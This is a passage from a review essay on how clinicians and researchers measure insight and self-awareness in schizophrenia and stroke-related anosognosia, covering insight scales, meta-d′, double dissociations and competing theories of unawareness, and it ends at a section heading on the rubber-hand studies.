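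The Scale to Assess Unawareness of Mental Disorder (SUMD) is more detailed. *Clinical and cognitive insight in schizophrenia and their relationship with neurocognition* (Chen and Gao, 2026) lists its general items, which cover awareness of the disorder, of the effects of medication and of the social consequences. For individual symptoms, the clinician separately rates whether the patient is aware of the symptom and whether the patient attributes it to the disorder. For example, a woman may say that she hears a voice nobody else can hear and that her neighbor transmits it. She is aware of the symptom but does not attribute it to the disorder. Higher scores mean less awareness.

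Many studies use a much quicker measure, item G12 of the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), a 30-item interview for the symptoms of schizophrenia. G12 gives a single rating for lack of judgment and insight on a seven-point scale, so it cannot show which kind of insight is missing. Even so, it correlated at 0.67 with the SUMD in a study that Hazan, Tayfur and colleagues (2025) review in *Instruments for assessing insight in psychosis*.

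Hazan and colleagues compared 15 insight scales and found no accepted gold standard against which to check them. Agreement between scales can also depend on the order in which researchers give them. The Birchwood Insight Scale, a short self-report questionnaire, had a correlation of 0.39 with the SUMD when patients took the two in one order and 0.80 in the other. The first scale may have influenced answers to the second, for example by making patients want to be consistent. If so, even the 0.80 correlation partly reflects the effect of having just answered similar questions.

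Few of the 15 scales have evidence that their scores change when patients' conditions change. Scores on the Birchwood scale tracked recovery, and scores on a scale by the psychiatrists Ivana Marková and Germán Berrios improved by the time patients left hospital. For most of the others, a stable score could mean either that insight has not changed or that the scale did not detect a change.

The Beck Cognitive Insight Scale has patients answer 15 items about how they treat their own beliefs, not about whether they are ill. Some items measure self-reflectiveness, the willingness to consider other explanations and accept feedback. The rest measure self-certainty, or confidence in one's own judgment. The overall score is self-reflectiveness minus self-certainty, and a higher score means better cognitive insight.

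Subtracting self-certainty from self-reflectiveness can hide differences between people. Someone who scores 14 for self-reflectiveness and 9 for self-certainty gets 5, and so does someone who scores 20 and 15, even though the second person considers many more alternatives and is much surer of being right. The two scores are therefore worth reporting separately.

Hazan and colleagues cite a correlation of only 0.16 between cognitive insight and clinical insight, the patient's recognition of being ill. Chen and Gao describe a one-year follow-up in which average scores on the Beck scale fell while awareness on the SUMD improved. A patient can evidently accept a diagnosis without becoming more open-minded in general. Someone can carefully question their own beliefs and still conclude that they aren't ill.

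### Insight or agreement with the doctor

*Assessing cognitive insight in nonpsychiatric individuals and outpatients with schizophrenia in Taiwan* notes that people with schizophrenia often disagree with professionals about what their experiences are and whether they need medication, and that researchers often call this "poor insight". But a scale that gives points for accepting treatment may measure whether the patient agrees with the doctor rather than what the patient knows. A man who knows he has schizophrenia but refuses a drug because it made him gain 30 kilos would lose points for a reasonable decision.

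Some of the evidence for these scales is open to the same objection. Hazan and colleagues report that involuntary hospital patients scored lower on David's interview than voluntary patients, and they treat this as evidence that the interview is valid. But many involuntary patients are in hospital because they refused treatment, and the interview includes items on treatment. A result from the Insight and Treatment Attitudes Questionnaire is more worrying. Patients' scores rose during their hospital stay, but the rise did not correlate with any change in their symptoms. They may have gained real understanding while their symptoms stayed the same, or they may have learned which answers the staff wanted. *Insight in schizophrenia is associated with psychoeducation and social support* points out that these assessments depend on what patients say, and patients can repeat what others have told them.

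Culture makes insight harder to judge. Societies explain psychosis differently, and a patient who blames spirits may be giving the explanation that everyone around them accepts. Hazan and colleagues found that researchers had developed most of the 15 scales in North America or Europe, and that nobody had formally tested whether any of them measures the same thing in different cultures.

David's model partly answers this, because it treats acceptance of treatment as one of three dimensions. Researchers can leave that dimension out, so that the man who refuses his drug still scores for knowing that he is ill. *A pilot 1-year follow-up randomised controlled trial comparing metacognitive training to psychoeducation* adds that studies of separate groups of patients in their first episode of psychosis have reproduced the three dimensions. Other analyses separate them less clearly. In a short version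 of the SUMD, awareness of illness and of the need for treatment formed a single factor, meaning that patients who did well on one tended to do well on the other. The same happened when researchers pooled items from four scales. This could be because people who know they are ill usually want help, or because both sets of items measure willingness to go along with psychiatry, and the statistics are consistent with both explanations.

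Supporters can also point out that poor insight predicts relapse, readmission and worse functioning at work and in relationships, which all matter whatever the doctor thinks. But merely agreeing with the doctor could predict these outcomes too, since patients who agree are more likely to take their medication.

The insight paradox, as Chen and Gao call it, provides a better argument. Patients with more insight tend to be slightly more depressed and to rate their quality of life lower, especially if they have absorbed society's contempt for mental illness. People who were only saying what the doctor wanted to hear would have little reason to feel worse for it. This suggests that many patients mean what they say, but not that they worked out for themselves that they are ill, because accepting a frightening label on a doctor's authority could be just as depressing.

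For a study of self-models, the symptom items of the SUMD are a safer measure than a total that includes attitudes to treatment. The symptom items measure whether a patient notices, for example, that she hears voices. Her attitude to treatment also reflects her judgment about whether to take a particular drug, which depends partly on its side effects and on what she wants from life.

### Confidence in one answer at a time

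Psychologists can avoid relying on relatives or diagnoses by giving people a task with right and wrong answers and asking them to rate their confidence in each answer they give. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish metacognitive bias, a general tendency to give high or low ratings, from metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. The two invented people below each answer 200 questions and get 140 right.

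| Invented person | Highly confident when right | Highly confident when wrong | Highly confident overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of nearly everything | 126 of 140 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) | 90% |
| Cautious | 56 of 140 (40%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 30% |

The cautious person sounds less confident but knows far better which of their answers to trust. A simple correlation between confidence and accuracy would not reliably separate these two traits, because it also depends on how freely someone uses the high ratings. If a very modest person rates every answer as a guess, the correlation can't be calculated because the ratings don't vary.

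The measure called meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime") deals with this by building on an older one, d′, which describes performance on the task itself. In a memory test where people say whether they have seen each word before,

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of old words that someone calls old, and the false-alarm rate is the share of new words that they call old. The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of about 2, while guessing gives a d′ of 0.

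To find meta-d′, researchers imagine an ideal observer whose confidence uses all the evidence that went into the answer. For each possible d′, they use the theory to plot how often this observer would be highly confident when right against how often it would be highly confident when wrong. They then find the curve that best fits the real person's ratings, and the d′ for that curve is the person's meta-d′. Meta-d′ stays the same if the person becomes more confident about everything, because they move along the same curve, but it rises if they get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because they move to a higher curve.

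Meta-d′ and d′ are in the same units, so dividing meta-d′ by d′ measures how efficiently a person judges their own answers. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, and 30% of the evidence behind the answers is missing from the confidence ratings. A meta-d′ of zero means that confidence is unrelated to accuracy, and a negative value means that the person is more confident when wrong.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested meta-d′, this ratio and 15 other measures on large existing datasets. To check the measures' validity, Rahnev altered some of the trials, lowering confidence by one point on right answers and raising it by one on wrong answers. Average meta-d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98 when 2% of trials were altered, and to 0.72 when 6% were. All 17 measures fell as they should, and most depended only weakly on bias. However,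 many depended strongly on how well people did the task, and most gave poor agreement when the same people took the test again. *Measuring metacognitive performance* likewise found that the ratio has quite poor test-retest reliability with the usual number of trials, which makes it better for comparing groups than for diagnosing one patient.

Because these measures depend on task performance, researchers have probably overestimated the metacognitive deficit in schizophrenia. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of metacognitive abilities in individuals with schizophrenia* (Rouy, Saliou and colleagues, 2021) combined 42 studies with 1,425 patients. Patients' confidence tracked their accuracy less well than healthy people's did, by 0.57 standard deviations. But patients also did worse on the tasks, and people find it harder to judge their answers on difficult tasks. In the seven studies that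 controlled for this, the deficit was only 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% credible interval from a deficit of 0.60 to an advantage of 0.16.

Six of those seven studies tested perception, while most of the studies outside that group tested memory, where the deficits were larger. Some of the difference between 0.57 and 0.23 may therefore come from the type of task. Rouy and colleagues had also planned to test whether these deficits accompany poor clinical insight, but they found too little data.

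Meta-d′ can also miss an outdated self-model because it is designed to ignore bias, a person's overall tendency to be too confident or not confident enough. Suppose a woman's memory has failed, but she is as confident in it as she was ten years ago. If her confidence is still a little higher when she is right, she might have a respectable meta-d′ despite being far too confident overall. To detect the problem, clinicians have to compare her average confidence with her actual score.

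### Insight and general cognition

Patients with lower scores on tests of memory, attention and planning tend to have less insight, but the relationship is weak, which suggests that poor insight is not simply a result of poor thinking. Chen and Gao summarize two earlier meta-analyses of psychosis. One combined 35 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between insight and overall cognitive performance. The other combined 72 studies and found correlations from 0.13 to 0.20, depending on the type of cognition.

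The largest meta-analysis, *Relationship of poor insight to neurocognition, social cognition, and psychiatric symptoms* (2020), covers 123 studies and 14,932 patients with schizophrenia. Its correlations are with poor insight, so a negative correlation means that patients who did better on a test tended to have more insight.

| Measure | Correlation with poor insight |
|---|---|
| Six areas of cognition | −0.04 to −0.13 |
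| Theory of mind (working out what others think) | −0.23 |
| Negative symptoms, such as withdrawal | 0.20 |
| Reality distortion (delusions and hallucinations) | 0.28 |
| Disorganized thought and behavior | 0.29 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common. For the most strongly correlated of the six cognitive areas, that share is less than 2%. Imprecise scales make any correlation look smaller than it is, but not by enough to matter here. If both the insight scale and the cognitive test had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.19 would appear as 0.13, and even 0.19 corresponds to less than 4% of the variation.

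The larger correlations with symptoms call for caution because part of the correlation between insight and reality distortion may come from counting one belief twice. A patient who is certain that the neighbor transmits the voice has a delusion and, for the same reason, scores badly on attributing the voice to illness. With the PANSS, the same clinician may also rate insight and reality distortion in one interview, which could inflate the correlation further.

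On the Beck scale of cognitive insight, self-reflectiveness had no reliable relationship with cognitive performance, but patients with higher self-certainty did somewhat worse on tests of memory and intelligence (correlations of −0.14 to −0.23). This is another reason not to rely on the difference between the two scores.

Chen and Gao conclude that ordinary cognitive ability is too weak an explanation and propose that insight depends more directly on being able to fit one's experiences into a coherent account of oneself. Researchers measure this ability by asking patients to tell the story of their lives and their illness, then rating the transcript. Patients with good insight get higher ratings, even after adjustment for symptom severity. But Chen and Gao's example of this ability is a patient who explains that his voices are symptoms of an illness and get worse under stress. The two measures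 may correlate partly because the same answer would also do well on the SUMD. Chen and Gao also acknowledge that no study has yet tested their full proposal, that cognitive ability supports this kind of self-understanding, which in turn supports insight.

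## Experiments showing that awareness can be partly lost

Many patients are aware of their impairments in some ways but not in others. Some complain about their poor memory but insist that a paralyzed arm works. Others say the arm works but pick up a tray the way a one-armed person would. Psychologists call this pattern a dissociation, in which a person loses one ability but keeps a related one. A total score on an awareness questionnaire can't show this pattern, because it treats awareness as a single quantity.

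Most experiments on partial loss of awareness involve hemiplegia, paralysis of one side of the body, because an examiner can easily check a patient's claim that they can move. The patients have usually had a stroke in the right half of the brain, which controls the left side of the body.

### Aware of one loss but not another

Bisiach and colleagues introduced their scale in *Unawareness of disease following lesions of the right hemisphere* (1986). They studied unawareness of paralysis and of blindness in part of the visual field in 97 patients with right-hemisphere damage. Gainotti (2023) reports in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* that 12 of 36 patients in that study were unaware of their paralysis, and 28 of 32 were unaware of their visual loss.

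These figures alone don't show that there are two kinds of awareness. Partial blindness is easy to miss because the missing area doesn't look like anything, whereas a paralyzed arm is easy to see. If a stroke weakened a single general ability to notice problems, patients would miss the blindness more often than the paralysis.

To rule this out, researchers need patients with the opposite pattern, who notice the subtle loss and miss the obvious one. The two patterns together make a double dissociation. Gainotti describes how Jehkonen and colleagues looked for one in 57 patients with recent right-hemisphere strokes. They compared awareness of weakness on the left side with awareness of neglect, a tendency to ignore whatever is on the left. Ten patients knew about their weakness but not their neglect, and two knew about their neglect but not their weakness.

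Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, tested more abilities in 64 paralyzed stroke patients. They tested movement and asked patients how well they had done. They also had patients estimate their short-term memory and verbal fluency before and after tests of each. Patients did not generally overestimate their other abilities, and double dissociations indicated that unawareness could be specific to paralysis. The table gives Gainotti's figures for this study and two others, one by Berti and colleagues.

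| Study | Unaware of paralysis | Unaware of neglect or visual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bisiach and colleagues | 12 of 36 (33%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Marcel and colleagues, right-hemisphere patients | 12 of 42 (29%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Berti and colleagues | 9 of 34 (26%) | 8 of 17 (47%) for neglect in drawing, 6 of 10 (60%) for neglect in reading |

Gainotti proposes that the right hemisphere works more automatically and less consciously than the left, so people are less likely to notice when its automatic functions fail. He also suggests that some patients overlook their paralysis because they neglect the left arm along with everything else on the left. Neglect can't explain every case because, according to *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, only about half of patients with anosognosia neglect the space around them, and about a third neglect their own body.

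Unawareness can also differ between limbs. For *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness in patients*, Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011) interviewed 12 patients with anosognosia for hemiplegia. Three were less aware of their paralysis in the arm than in the leg, and five were less aware of it in the leg. One woman, NC, showed unawareness on all eight questions about her leg but only three of the nine about her arm. Four of the 12 were fully aware of all their problems except paralysis. Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018) add in *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness* that patients can be aware of lost sensation but unaware of paralysis. In rare cases, patients recognize that a limb can't move but deny that it is theirs.

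These studies are limited by how few patients show the less common pattern. Jehkonen's double dissociation depends on two of 57 patients, so two misleading interviews could have produced it. That explanation is less likely because Marcel's and Bisiach's groups also found double dissociations in separate samples.

### Saying one thing and doing another

Someone with two working hands lifts a tea tray by both ends, with the right hand at the right end, but someone with only one working hand has to grip it nearer the middle. Moro and colleagues used this difference to look for implicit awareness, which shows in a patient's actions but not in what the patient says.

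Researchers showed 12 patients five objects, including a tray with glasses on it, an umbrella and a large saucepan, and asked how many hands they would use to lift each one. The patients said they could use both. An examiner demonstrated the two-handed lift, and then the patients tried it. The researchers recorded where each patient's right hand went, with 0% for the right end of the object and 50% for the middle.

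Five patients averaged more than 25%, the researchers' threshold for implicit awareness. Two others gripped every object at the far right, as if the left hand were about to take the other end. The remaining five moved their grip toward the middle only for the umbrella, the long rod or both, perhaps because a long object drew their attention to the left.

The count of five depends heavily on the threshold. Four of these patients averaged between 25% and 29%. Only the fifth, at 40%, came close to the five aware patients who did the same task, who averaged between 43% and 50%. One of the four, TD, had acknowledged his paralysis on every interview question about his arm and leg and had erred only on questions about what he could do in daily life, so his grip may have reflected something he could already say.

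Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, made a similar comparison in 30 patients with right-hemisphere damage. They compared patients' answers on the VATA-M, the picture questionnaire about two-handed tasks, with how the patients approached real tasks that were easier with two hands but possible with one. Some patients' answers and actions disagreed, and feedback affected answers and actions differently. However, patients who were unaware of their impairment tended to start the tasks as if they had two working hands, so their actions generally agreed with their denials.

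Reaction times can reveal awareness of paralysis without patients having to use the paralyzed arm. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes a 2007 experiment in which Nardone and colleagues had patients who were unaware of their paralysis respond to targets while distracting words appeared. The patients were slower than healthy people when the words were about paralysis, but not when they were neutral. This comparison can't show whether the patients were reacting to paralysis in particular, because any upsetting word might slow someone who has just had a stroke.

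*Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010) reports a better-controlled experiment with 14 patients paralyzed on the left side, seven of whom were unaware of their paralysis. The patients had to hold back the word that would naturally complete a sentence. Some sentences were about disabilities like their own, some were about other unpleasant things and some were neutral. Compared with the aware patients, the unaware patients were slowed more by the disability sentences than by the other unpleasant ones. Yet when the unaware patients rated the same sentences, they said the disability ones did not apply to them. Six of the seven showed this pattern individually.

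The meaning of the slowing is less clear. If knowing about the paralysis were enough to slow people down, it should have slowed the aware patients too. The extra delay looks more like a conflict between something a patient has registered and something the patient denies. A patient who sincerely believes that her arm works might have this conflict, but so might one who is fighting off a painful fact, and we can't distinguish the two from seven patients' reaction times.

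Jenkinson and Fotopoulou's *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* mentions patients with the reverse pattern, who admit that they are paralyzed but try to walk anyway. Moro's patient PS is a less clear example. He showed unawareness on only one of 23 interview points, but during a later task he gripped most of the objects at the far right and said that he could use both hands. What he said had changed since the interview, so his words were mistaken as well as his actions.

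In *Unawareness for motor impairment and distorted perception of task difficulty*, Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala gave 73 stroke patients a less direct test, the Errand Choice Test. The person taking it sees pairs of everyday tasks, such as combing one's hair (one hand) and folding a sheet in half (two hands), and chooses which would be easier at the moment. A patient who takes the paralysis into account should keep choosing the one-handed task, which earns a higher score. Healthy volunteers took the test twice, once as themselves and once imagining that they couldn't move one arm.

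| Group | Average score out of 405 |
|---|---|
| Healthy people, answering as themselves | 241 |
| Healthy people, imagining a paralyzed arm | 389 |
| Patients aware of their impairment | 387 |
| Patients unaware of their impairment | 236 |

The unaware patients chose much as healthy people do, which would be expected if they were consulting a self-model from before the stroke. The researchers partly guaranteed this result by classifying patients as unaware if they scored below 318 on this same test. But the patients' average could have been anywhere below 318, and it was within 6 points of the healthy average.

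### Judging oneself and judging someone else

Marcel and colleagues asked patients how well they could do various tasks, and then how well the examiner could do them in the patient's condition. Some patients who overestimated themselves did not overestimate the examiner. Answering the second question correctly requires some information about one's own condition, so these patients apparently had information that they left out when speaking about themselves. Pride could also explain their answers, though, since admitting that the examiner would struggle doesn't hurt the patient's pride.

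The experiments in *Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (2022) varied the perspective of a question independently of the person it was about. The participants were 34 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, half of them unaware of their paralysis. The unaware patients acknowledged their own paralysis more readily when asked from a third-person perspective than from a first-person one. The perspective made no significant difference to the aware patients. Watching oneself on video gives a similar outside view, which is one reason researchers have tried it as a treatment.

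When the questions were about another patient's abilities, the unaware group did somewhat worse than the aware group, but the difference was only a trend, and the perspective had no effect. The study gives good evidence that unaware patients can admit more about themselves from an outside view, but it doesn't show that they judge other people normally. With 17 patients in each group, a difference must be about one standard deviation for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so a sizable problem with judging others could easily appear as only a trend.

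Moro and colleagues asked 11 of their patients whether they could do ten things, such as cutting meat, driving a car and dancing. Ten to 15 minutes later, they asked the same questions about a paralyzed patient of the same sex and similar age, who was sitting opposite in a wheelchair. Four patients misjudged specifically themselves, and the other seven misjudged both people. The clearest cases were CF and MD, who were wrong about themselves on all ten actions and right about the other patient on all ten. AG made more errors about the other patient (ten) than about herself (six).

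The wheelchair was a strong clue that the other patient couldn't dance or drive. It may have helped CF and MD, but it can't have made the task trivial, since most of the patients still made mistakes. Some people clearly misjudge only themselves, but more patients in this small group misjudged both themselves and the other patient.

### Knowing about a problem and noticing it happen

In 1989, the neuropsychologist Bruce Crosson and his colleagues arranged awareness after brain injury as a pyramid with three levels, each depending on those below it. Intellectual awareness, at the base, is knowing that one has a problem. Emergent awareness is recognizing the problem while it is happening. Anticipatory awareness, at the top, is foreseeing the problem and planning around it. A woman with a poor memory might know that she forgets things, realize in the shop that she has forgotten what to buy, or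 write a list before she leaves home.

In 2000, Joan Toglia and Ursula Kirk revised this model, replacing the ranked levels with two parts that influence each other: the knowledge and beliefs about oneself that a person brings to a task, and online awareness, which is what the person notices during it. Online awareness can vary between tasks. *Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-awareness of Deficits after Acquired Brain Injury* notes that most models now make some version of this distinction, and that questionnaires comparing patients with relatives measure only offline awareness, meaning awareness outside the task. A patient could therefore do badly on the Patient Competency Rating Scale and still notice mistakes while making them.

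The models differ on whether someone can notice failures without already knowing about the problem. Moro and colleagues tested this by asking their 12 patients to try five two-handed actions, such as tying a knot, clapping and dealing cards. For each action, a patient scored 3 if they recognized the problem on hearing the instruction, 2 if during the attempt, 1 if after failing and 0 if never. AG scored 14 out of 15, NC 9 and SG 8, although all three had denied most of their paralysis in the interview. SA, by contrast, scored 1.

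The researchers counted AG, NC and SG as having emergent awareness because they scored above the group's third quartile, the point that separates the top quarter from the rest. MD, with 7 points, just missed the cutoff of 7.25. In a group of 12, this rule would pick out about three patients however well or badly the group did, so the result doesn't show how common emergent awareness is. The individual scores are more informative, especially AG's, which is hard to reconcile with a pyramid in which noticing depends on knowing.

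AG and NC, who did best at recognizing their failures, were the two patients who had gripped every object at the far right in the gripping task. Across all 12 patients, scores on the two tasks correlated at −0.68. If a single general ability determined performance on both tasks, the correlation should be positive. With only 12 patients, the size of the correlation is uncertain, but the whole 95% confidence interval, from about −0.90 to −0.17, is below zero.

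Noticing a failure doesn't necessarily change what a person believes afterward. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe NS, a 27-year-old man who was still unaware of his paralysis more than a year after a head injury. When an examiner asked him to lift his paralyzed limbs, he tried hard, failed and said in surprise, "oh, dear me, it's not moving", but the insight didn't last. Marcel and colleagues found other patients who noticed failed movements but soon forgot them and seemed unable to update what they knew about their bodies. Patients with Alzheimer's disease gained similarly short-lived insight from taking a memory test.

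Other patients in Marcel's study didn't notice the failures even as they happened. Bottini and colleagues suggest that the two groups have different problems. Patients who claim to have moved when they haven't may have lost the ability to monitor their movements. Patients who recognize a failure once they have tried may still monitor their movements normally but start with an outdated belief that the arm works. Both groups would say beforehand that they could clap, so an interview would not distinguish them.

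Marcel and colleagues also report a double dissociation between unawareness of failed movements and unawareness of the paralysis itself, so neither kind of awareness seems to depend entirely on the other. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* likewise reports that people's awareness of their errors did not correlate significantly with their general knowledge of their deficits. This is weaker evidence because a small study can easily miss a real correlation.

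Error awareness may also be impaired in its own way. In *Cognitive control of conscious error awareness* (Logan, Hill and Larson, 2015), 24 people with brain injuries and 37 healthy people did a task in which they had to hold back a response on some trials. The healthy people got better at noticing their mistakes as the task went on, while the patients stayed at about the same level. Average awareness over the whole task would not have shown this difference in learning.

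### What a double dissociation can prove

In a double dissociation, some people notice their weakness but miss their neglect, and others notice their neglect but miss their weakness. This rules out the simplest explanation, that both tests depend on a single ability and one test is harder. If noticing neglect were just harder, nobody would show the second pattern. Finding both patterns implies that at least one process matters more for noticing weakness and at least one other matters more for noticing neglect.

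This doesn't prove that the brain has a separate monitor for each ability, or that the two kinds of awareness share nothing. One monitor could receive information about the arm and about vision through separate channels, and damage to one channel would leave the patient unaware of only one loss.

It also requires the patterns to be real, and imperfect tests can create them by chance. Researchers identify a dissociation by comparing two scores, and the difference between two scores is often less reliable than either score alone. If the scores are on the same scale and vary equally,

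reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the tests − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

If two tests each have a respectable reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the difference between their scores is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Half of the variation in that difference across patients is therefore measurement error.

The Errand Choice Test shows how this matters in practice. Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala compared it with the VATA-M in 71 patients.

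| | Aware on the Errand Choice Test | Unaware on the Errand Choice Test |
|---|---|---|
| Aware on the VATA-M | 34 | 4 |
| Unaware on the VATA-M | 15 | 18 |

The tests disagreed on 19 of the 71 patients (27%), with some in each direction. Random error alone could produce this apparent double dissociation. If both tests measured the same awareness and each misclassified 16% of patients at random, they would disagree on 2 × 0.16 × 0.84 ≈ 27% of patients.

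Random errors of this kind should split about evenly, with nine or ten patients in each direction, but the split was 15 to 4. A difference in strictness could explain the imbalance. The Errand Choice Test used a deliberately cautious cutoff, while the VATA-M also counted mild unawareness, so a mildly unaware patient could fail the VATA-M and pass the other test. If so, the case for two kinds of awareness depends mostly on the four patients with the opposite pattern. Their results may be genuine, since 28 patients who repeated the Errand Choice Test within three days got very similar scores (a correlation of 0.91). The best check would be to give the same patients both tests again and see whether each patient's results differed in the same direction as before.

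Small studies carry a further risk when researchers give many tests. Six tests make 15 possible pairs, so a study of 12 patients has 180 chances to find someone who does well on one test of a pair and badly on the other. Some of those cases will occur by chance, and researchers are most likely to devote a paragraph to the most surprising ones.

Patient PS's interview score differed significantly from those of the other patients (p = 0.003), but his gripping score did not (p = 0.295). He was therefore unusually aware in the interview and ordinary on the gripping task. These results don't show that the gap between his two scores was larger than chance would produce, which would require a test of the gap itself.

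### One monitor or several

The evidence is against the idea that all unawareness comes from the failure of a single general monitor. That idea doesn't easily explain why patients who deny their paralysis judge their other abilities reasonably well. It also predicts a correlation between Moro's two tasks with the opposite sign from the one observed. General mental decline isn't a convincing explanation either. The unaware patients in that study scored lower than aware patients on a standard test of mental function (20.7 against 24.7), but among the unaware patients, those with worse scores were not reliably less aware.

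The possibility of a single monitor with several damaged inputs is harder to dismiss. The damage would have to be subtler than the loss of sensation that doctors usually test, because being unable to feel a limb doesn't fully explain why patients are unaware that it is paralyzed. Bisiach and colleagues found double dissociations between unawareness and more basic neurological losses, so those losses are neither necessary nor sufficient for unawareness. Marcel and colleagues similarly found that no single factor or combination of factors accounted for all their patients.

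For movement, Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe a more specific model of a local monitor. A comparator checks the sensations the brain expects from a movement against those that arrive, and produces an error signal when they don't match. Damage to the comparator could leave a patient unaware that their arm failed to move without affecting what they know about their memory. But it wouldn't explain why some patients notice the failure and then forget it, or answer correctly about the examiner but wrongly about themselves. Those cases suggest that information about the paralysis exists but either doesn't reach the patient's description of themselves or doesn't stay there.

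Bottini and colleagues mention an alternative to separate monitors, in which the brain constantly combines its expectations with sensory evidence. If it gives too much weight to an old expectation, such as that an arm works, evidence of paralysis won't change its conclusion. The same mechanism could operate throughout the brain and fail for one limb or one kind of evidence at a time. Awareness would still be local in practice, because the expectations and evidence about an arm differ from those about memory.

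The evidence therefore fits several partly separate processes better than one general monitor, though nobody has shown how many there are. These processes are unlikely to be fully independent, since patients who were less aware on the VATA-M also tended to be less aware on the Errand Choice Test (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.48). A patient who describes his memory accurately may still misjudge what his arm can do, so a clinician has to ask about the arm as well and watch him try to use it.

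## Lesion studies and treatment trials: why awareness fails

A woman who can't lift her left arm after a stroke may insist that she can. She might not have received any evidence of the failure, she might have received it but still believe what was true before the stroke, or she might know she is paralyzed and be unable to bear admitting it. Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart by recording muscle activity, deceiving patients with a rubber hand, mapping brain damage and testing treatments.

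### Five explanations

In 1990, Levine argued that paralysis causes no sensation of its own, so patients have to discover it by trying to move and noticing that nothing happens. Someone who can't feel their paralyzed arm, seldom looks at it and has trouble drawing conclusions may never discover that it is paralyzed.

Other explanations involve the comparator, which checks each movement against what the brain expected. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe three. According to the neurologist Kenneth Heilman, the comparator works, but patients never form an intention to move, so the brain expects no movement and finds nothing wrong when none occurs. Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert proposed in 2000 that patients do intend to move, and that the brain's prediction of the movement is enough to make them feel they have moved. Contrary evidence doesn't register, either because the stroke damaged the areas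 that would receive it or because patients neglect the affected side. Anna Berti and her colleagues agree that patients intend to move but think the stroke damages the comparator itself.

In 1998, Agnew and Morris developed a theory of unawareness in Alzheimer's disease. In one form they describe, patients notice their mistakes, but the brain doesn't update its stored description of their abilities. The "petrified self" is a later version of this idea. *The neurological implications of metacognition* notes that their Cognitive Awareness Model also allows for a failed comparator, so failed updating is only part of the model's explanation.

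Martin Davies, Max Coltheart and their colleagues argue that such a stubborn false belief requires two impairments. One, such as a faulty comparator, leads the patient to believe that the arm moved. The other prevents the patient from rejecting that belief when doctors, relatives and repeated falls contradict it.

In the 1950s, Weinstein and Kahn explained unawareness as a motivated denial of illness. They asked relatives what the patients had been like before their illness. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* says that the unaware patients had more often used denial to cope with problems. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* adds that Weinstein and Kahn pointed to perfectionism and a dislike of weakness. But relatives who have just watched someone deny a paralysis may find it easier to remember earlier denials.

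| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Levine: the loss goes undiscovered | Unaware patients have lost feeling and have trouble reasoning, and a clear demonstration helps those who can follow it |
| Heilman: no intention to move | Patients asked to move the paralyzed arm don't try |
| Frith and colleagues, Berti and colleagues: the mismatch goes undetected | Patients do try, and the attempt overrides what they see |
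| Agnew and Morris: the self-description isn't updated | Patients recognize a failure, then return to the old belief |
| Davies and Coltheart: two impairments | Some aware patients have the same sensory or movement problem but can still evaluate beliefs |
| Weinstein and Kahn: motivated denial | Earlier personality matters more than the location of the damage |

### Whether unaware patients try to move

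When healthy people move either arm, the chest muscles on both sides contract. In 1994, Gold, Heilman and colleagues used this to look for an intention to move in one patient who was unaware of his weakness. Both chest muscles contracted when he squeezed a grip meter with his good hand. As Heilman's theory predicts, neither contracted when they asked him to use the weak one. However, the case description indicates that he could squeeze the meter with the weak hand, so Berti's team questioned whether he had anosognosia for hemiplegia.

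Other recordings showed the opposite. When Berti's team asked an unaware patient to reach with the paralyzed left arm, a muscle at the back left of the neck tensed, as it did in an aware patient and a healthy person. When Hildebrandt and Zieger asked a 59-year-old woman to use her paralyzed arm, they recorded muscle and skin responses from it, although she remained paralyzed and unaware of her paralysis.

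These are single cases, but two experiments with more patients also suggest that unaware patients plan movements. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) describes a study in which Garbarini and colleagues asked three blindfolded patients who were unaware of their paralysis to draw lines with the right hand and circles with the paralyzed left. The lines became oval, as they do when healthy people draw both shapes at once. Patients who knew they were paralyzed did not show this effect, perhaps because they made less effort to move a hand they knew wouldn't respond.

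Jenkinson, Edelstyn and Ellis tested planning without asking patients to try to move the paralyzed hand. They showed people a two-colored handle at various angles, asked which half their thumb would touch if they grasped it, and compared the answers with real grips. For the paralyzed hand, they estimated the grip from the good hand's, since the two hands are mirror images. Predicted and actual grips matched about 80% of the time both in the eight patients who were unaware of their paralysis and in the ten who were aware of it. The 22 healthy people did better, so the strokes had somewhat impaired planning, but this impairment could not explain why only some patients were unaware.

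Heilman's theory may fit Gold's patient, but it doesn't fit most of the others. It also can't easily explain why some patients say they have just moved the arm, since a patient who never intended to move it should have no reason to think they had.

Still, trying to move can improve awareness. Adair and colleagues studied four people with epilepsy who were preparing for surgery. An injected barbiturate briefly shut down part of the brain, leaving them paralyzed on one side and unaware of it. Three became more aware after trying to move the arm, and the fourth did so only after also seeing the result. Heilman's theory could explain the first three, since forming an intention would give the comparator something to check. But all four cases fit Levine's theory at least as well, because the patients discovered the paralysis once they had evidence of it.

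### The false hand

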